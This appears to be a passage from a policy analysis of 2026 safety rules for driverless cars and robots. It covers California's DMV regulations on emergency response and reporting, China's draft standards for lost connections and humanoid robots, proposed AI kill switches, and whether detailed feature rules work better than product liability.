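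The 30-second limit applies only to the time taken to answer. If the car then blocks a fire engine for ten minutes while the caller and the person who answered work out how to move it, the company has still met the limit.

The two-minute rule has a similar weakness. When an emergency official sends a message identifying an area for driverless cars to leave or avoid, the company has two minutes to send that instruction to its fleet, but this limit doesn't cover how long the cars take to clear the area. The California DMV's announcement describes a stricter duty, under which cars already inside must leave and no others may enter, but it gives no deadline for leaving. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its definition of an avoidance area to match state law after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law.

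A fire commander therefore cannot count on an empty street two minutes after sending the message. A car might take two minutes to receive the instruction and another four to get through traffic, or it might have lost its connection and never receive the instruction. Requiring companies to report how long each car took to leave would be a better addition than a fixed deadline for clearing the area, which would be unfair to a company whose car was stuck behind a bus.

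The regulations do not require every car to have a manual override that lets someone on the scene move it. If a car has one, the company must give police and firefighters access and train them to use it. Without one, firefighters depend on remote staff and a working link to move the car, unless they can tow or push it.

The state law behind these rules, which FindLaw reproduces, exempts commercial trucks of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more from the voice-device and override requirements, but their operators still need the phone line. The exemption is questionable because a stopped truck can block more of the road than a car and is harder to tow.

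### Which stopped cars a company has to report

Until this year, California's DMV learned about stopped driverless cars mainly from news reports and social media, according to the State Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). From late August 2026, the regulations require companies to file monthly reports of "vehicle immobilizations", stating where each car stopped, for how long and how someone moved it. Companies must also report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks or was within 50 metres of another of their stopped cars. Reports of cars stopped near each other could help reveal a shared failure like the one in Wuhan.

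The definition of an immobilization may exclude many of the stops that caused trouble in San Francisco. It covers a car that stops in an active lane, cannot continue driving itself, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it. Waymo's fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more during the power cut, according to the California State Assembly paper, but people had to retrieve cars by hand about 63 times. If the other cars resumed driving themselves once a remote worker answered, Waymo might have to report about 4% of these stops. However, the reporting form includes cars that a remote assistant moved by command, which makes this reading less certain. A duty to report every stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane would be clearer.

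Companies testing vehicles must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. A report is required when a car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. The report must identify what triggered the braking, and the entry can be "no recognized object". A rise in such entries after an update would be good evidence that the new software was reacting to things that were not there.

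Commercial services do not have to report these events, according to the California State Assembly paper. This is unfortunate, since small changes show up sooner in larger fleets. Operators can still use the data, but the DMV will not see them unless it requests them.

The collision recorder rule also has a gap, because it requires at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision but none from afterwards. In the 2023 Cruise accident, the car hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the accident before the dragging began. The department can request more data after a crash, but it would be safer to require the recorder to keep running until someone has inspected the car.

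### Who may help a car remotely

California distinguishes between remote drivers, who steer or brake a car in real time, and remote assistants, who give it advice or a new goal. Remote drivers need a DMV permit, at least three years with a valid licence and a good driving record. Remote assistants need a valid licence, and the company must train and certify them for each type of request they answer. The DMV told legislators that a foreign licence counts, so companies can employ these staff outside the United States.

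A remote driver's distance from the car can add delay. If the driver sees an obstacle 0.25 seconds late, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels another 3.5 metres before the driver can react. The regulations set no limit on this delay, but the safety case must give the average and maximum delay for remote assistance and describe how the company tested its operations with those delays.

The rules also set no minimum number of remote assistants. A company must explain how it decides how many to have available, but the DMV has to judge whether the explanation is good enough. The San Francisco power cut suggests that the DMV should ask for calculations based on a whole district losing its traffic lights.

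Companies must continuously monitor the link to each car over a redundant network and describe what the car can do if the link weakens or fails. The rules do not require the car to respond in a particular way.

### China's standard for a lost connection

China plans a more specific rule. After robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan in March 2026, possibly because they had lost contact with Baidu's servers, 凤凰网 reported on a draft mandatory standard for automated driving systems. If communication is unstable or remote help fails, the standard would require the car's own system to carry out a reasonable control strategy without leaving the problem to remote staff. The drafters completed the version for final approval on 16 June, but in early July it was still a draft and not yet binding on carmakers.

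Regulators could test this requirement directly by switching off the link while a car is driving. They should do this on different kinds of road and with many cars at once.

The standard might not have prevented the Wuhan stoppage. If Baidu's servers sent every car a bad message, the link was working and a rule about lost connections would not have helped. Carmakers would also need to make each car check that a remote instruction is safe before following it.

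### Who could order an AI system to stop

American lawmakers have proposed "kill switches" for AI systems, some of which could control machines. On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on the most capable AI systems. Mills (2026), in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, reports that the order gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for them. *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026) reports that the order also puts the state's Government Operations Agency in charge of speeding up recent AI oversight laws.

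Governor Newsom's AI executive order does not itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026), so it gave no official the power to stop a model or a robot. It revives parts of a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Five days after signing the order, Newsom named the experts who would help carry it out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

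Proposals in Congress for shutdown switches in AI systems include Senate bill S. 5417 and legislation from Representatives Thomas Kean and Ted Lieu. Feldgoise and colleagues write that such switches could interrupt a system's operation or restrict activities that contribute to a harmful incident, and that some proposals would let government officials order their use. None had become law by mid-November. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

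A kill switch for a model in a data centre would not necessarily stop a robot safely. Suppose a frontier model plans the routes for all 100 warehouse robots. If an official shut it down, all the robots would lose their route planning at once, much as they would if the warehouse server failed. Robots with their own scanners, brakes and approved exit movements could move away from the fire exits and then stop. A law on AI shutdowns should therefore require companies to list the machines that depend on a model and show that those machines would remain safe without it.

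### An off switch for a robot's emotional mode

China's industry ministry proposed an ethics standard for humanoid robots on 2 December 2026 and is accepting public comments until 9 December. The standard includes a one-click switch that turns off a robot's emotional mode (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). The switch would not stop the robot from moving.

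The ministry wants to prevent people from becoming emotionally dependent on robots. The draft would also require each robot to have a tamper-proof identifier, so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever was responsible. The draft is one of nine mandatory standards planned for humanoids. Others cover mechanical safety, electrical safety and data recording, and are more relevant to falls and collisions. Giving the emotional switch and the emergency stop very different shapes and positions would help, since a frightened person may press the closest button.

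### Prescribing features or relying on liability

Companies have reason to dislike detailed rules, because a required part can become outdated and a company may install it without asking whether a different design would be safer. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm publication, argues that federal law may override some of California's design requirements, such as the voice device, because they encroach on areas the federal car-safety regulator controls. Carrier Atlas, a trade publication, describes California's approach as more prescriptive than those of at least 26 other states, and reports that many Californian companies had to test their largest trucks in states such as Texas because California had no clear way to approve them. This is good evidence that keeping a technology off the road does harm, but weaker evidence against requiring a phone line or a recorder.

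The alternative is to let makers choose their own designs and pay for the harm they cause. This gives them a reason to look for dangers that legislators haven't thought of, and the EU's new liability law strengthens that incentive by treating software as a product. The incentive is weaker in the UK. Osborne Clarke notes that the UK's 1987 law on defective products does not address software or AI. The Law Commission is reviewing product liability.

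Liability works best when one person suffers a serious injury and can identify the company responsible, so it is a poor remedy for a traffic jam. If each of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco had delayed 20 people by five minutes, those people would have lost about 2,650 hours in total, but nobody would have lost enough to make suing worthwhile. A patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late might have a much larger claim, but would have to prove that the delay rather than the illness caused the harm. Suing would have been even harder for Mirai's victims, because the attacks came from many thousands of devices made by different companies.

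California's experience also shows that regulators need more than one kind of penalty. Before 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and by June 2026 it had acted against just two companies, according to the California State Assembly paper. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The pedestrian accident followed less than two months later. A smaller fleet reduces accidents but does not correct the software, so it is unclear whether stronger action would have prevented this one.

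The other case involved a Pony.ai test car that hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Federal investigators found that a diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position. The mistake shut down the driving system, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The car would have satisfied a rule that only required a position check, but a test of what happened after the check raised an alarm could have revealed the danger.

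The new regulations let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, area or hours, or require a person in the car. The DMV can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. Since 1 July, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. However, according to the California State Assembly paper, the notices carry no set penalty. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, so the DMV may depend on the company to report its own violation.

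Requiring a specific feature makes most sense where the feature is simple and prevents a known harm to people who have no contract with the company. Unique passwords, emergency phone lines and collision recorders meet that test. The right way for a car to respond to a lost connection, or for a humanoid robot to kneel, varies too much for legislators to specify the design. Makers should choose the design, but regulators should test it under difficult conditions before relying on lawsuits to correct it. Any legal time limit should be based on what the people in danger need, such as the time until a car is out of a fire crew's way.
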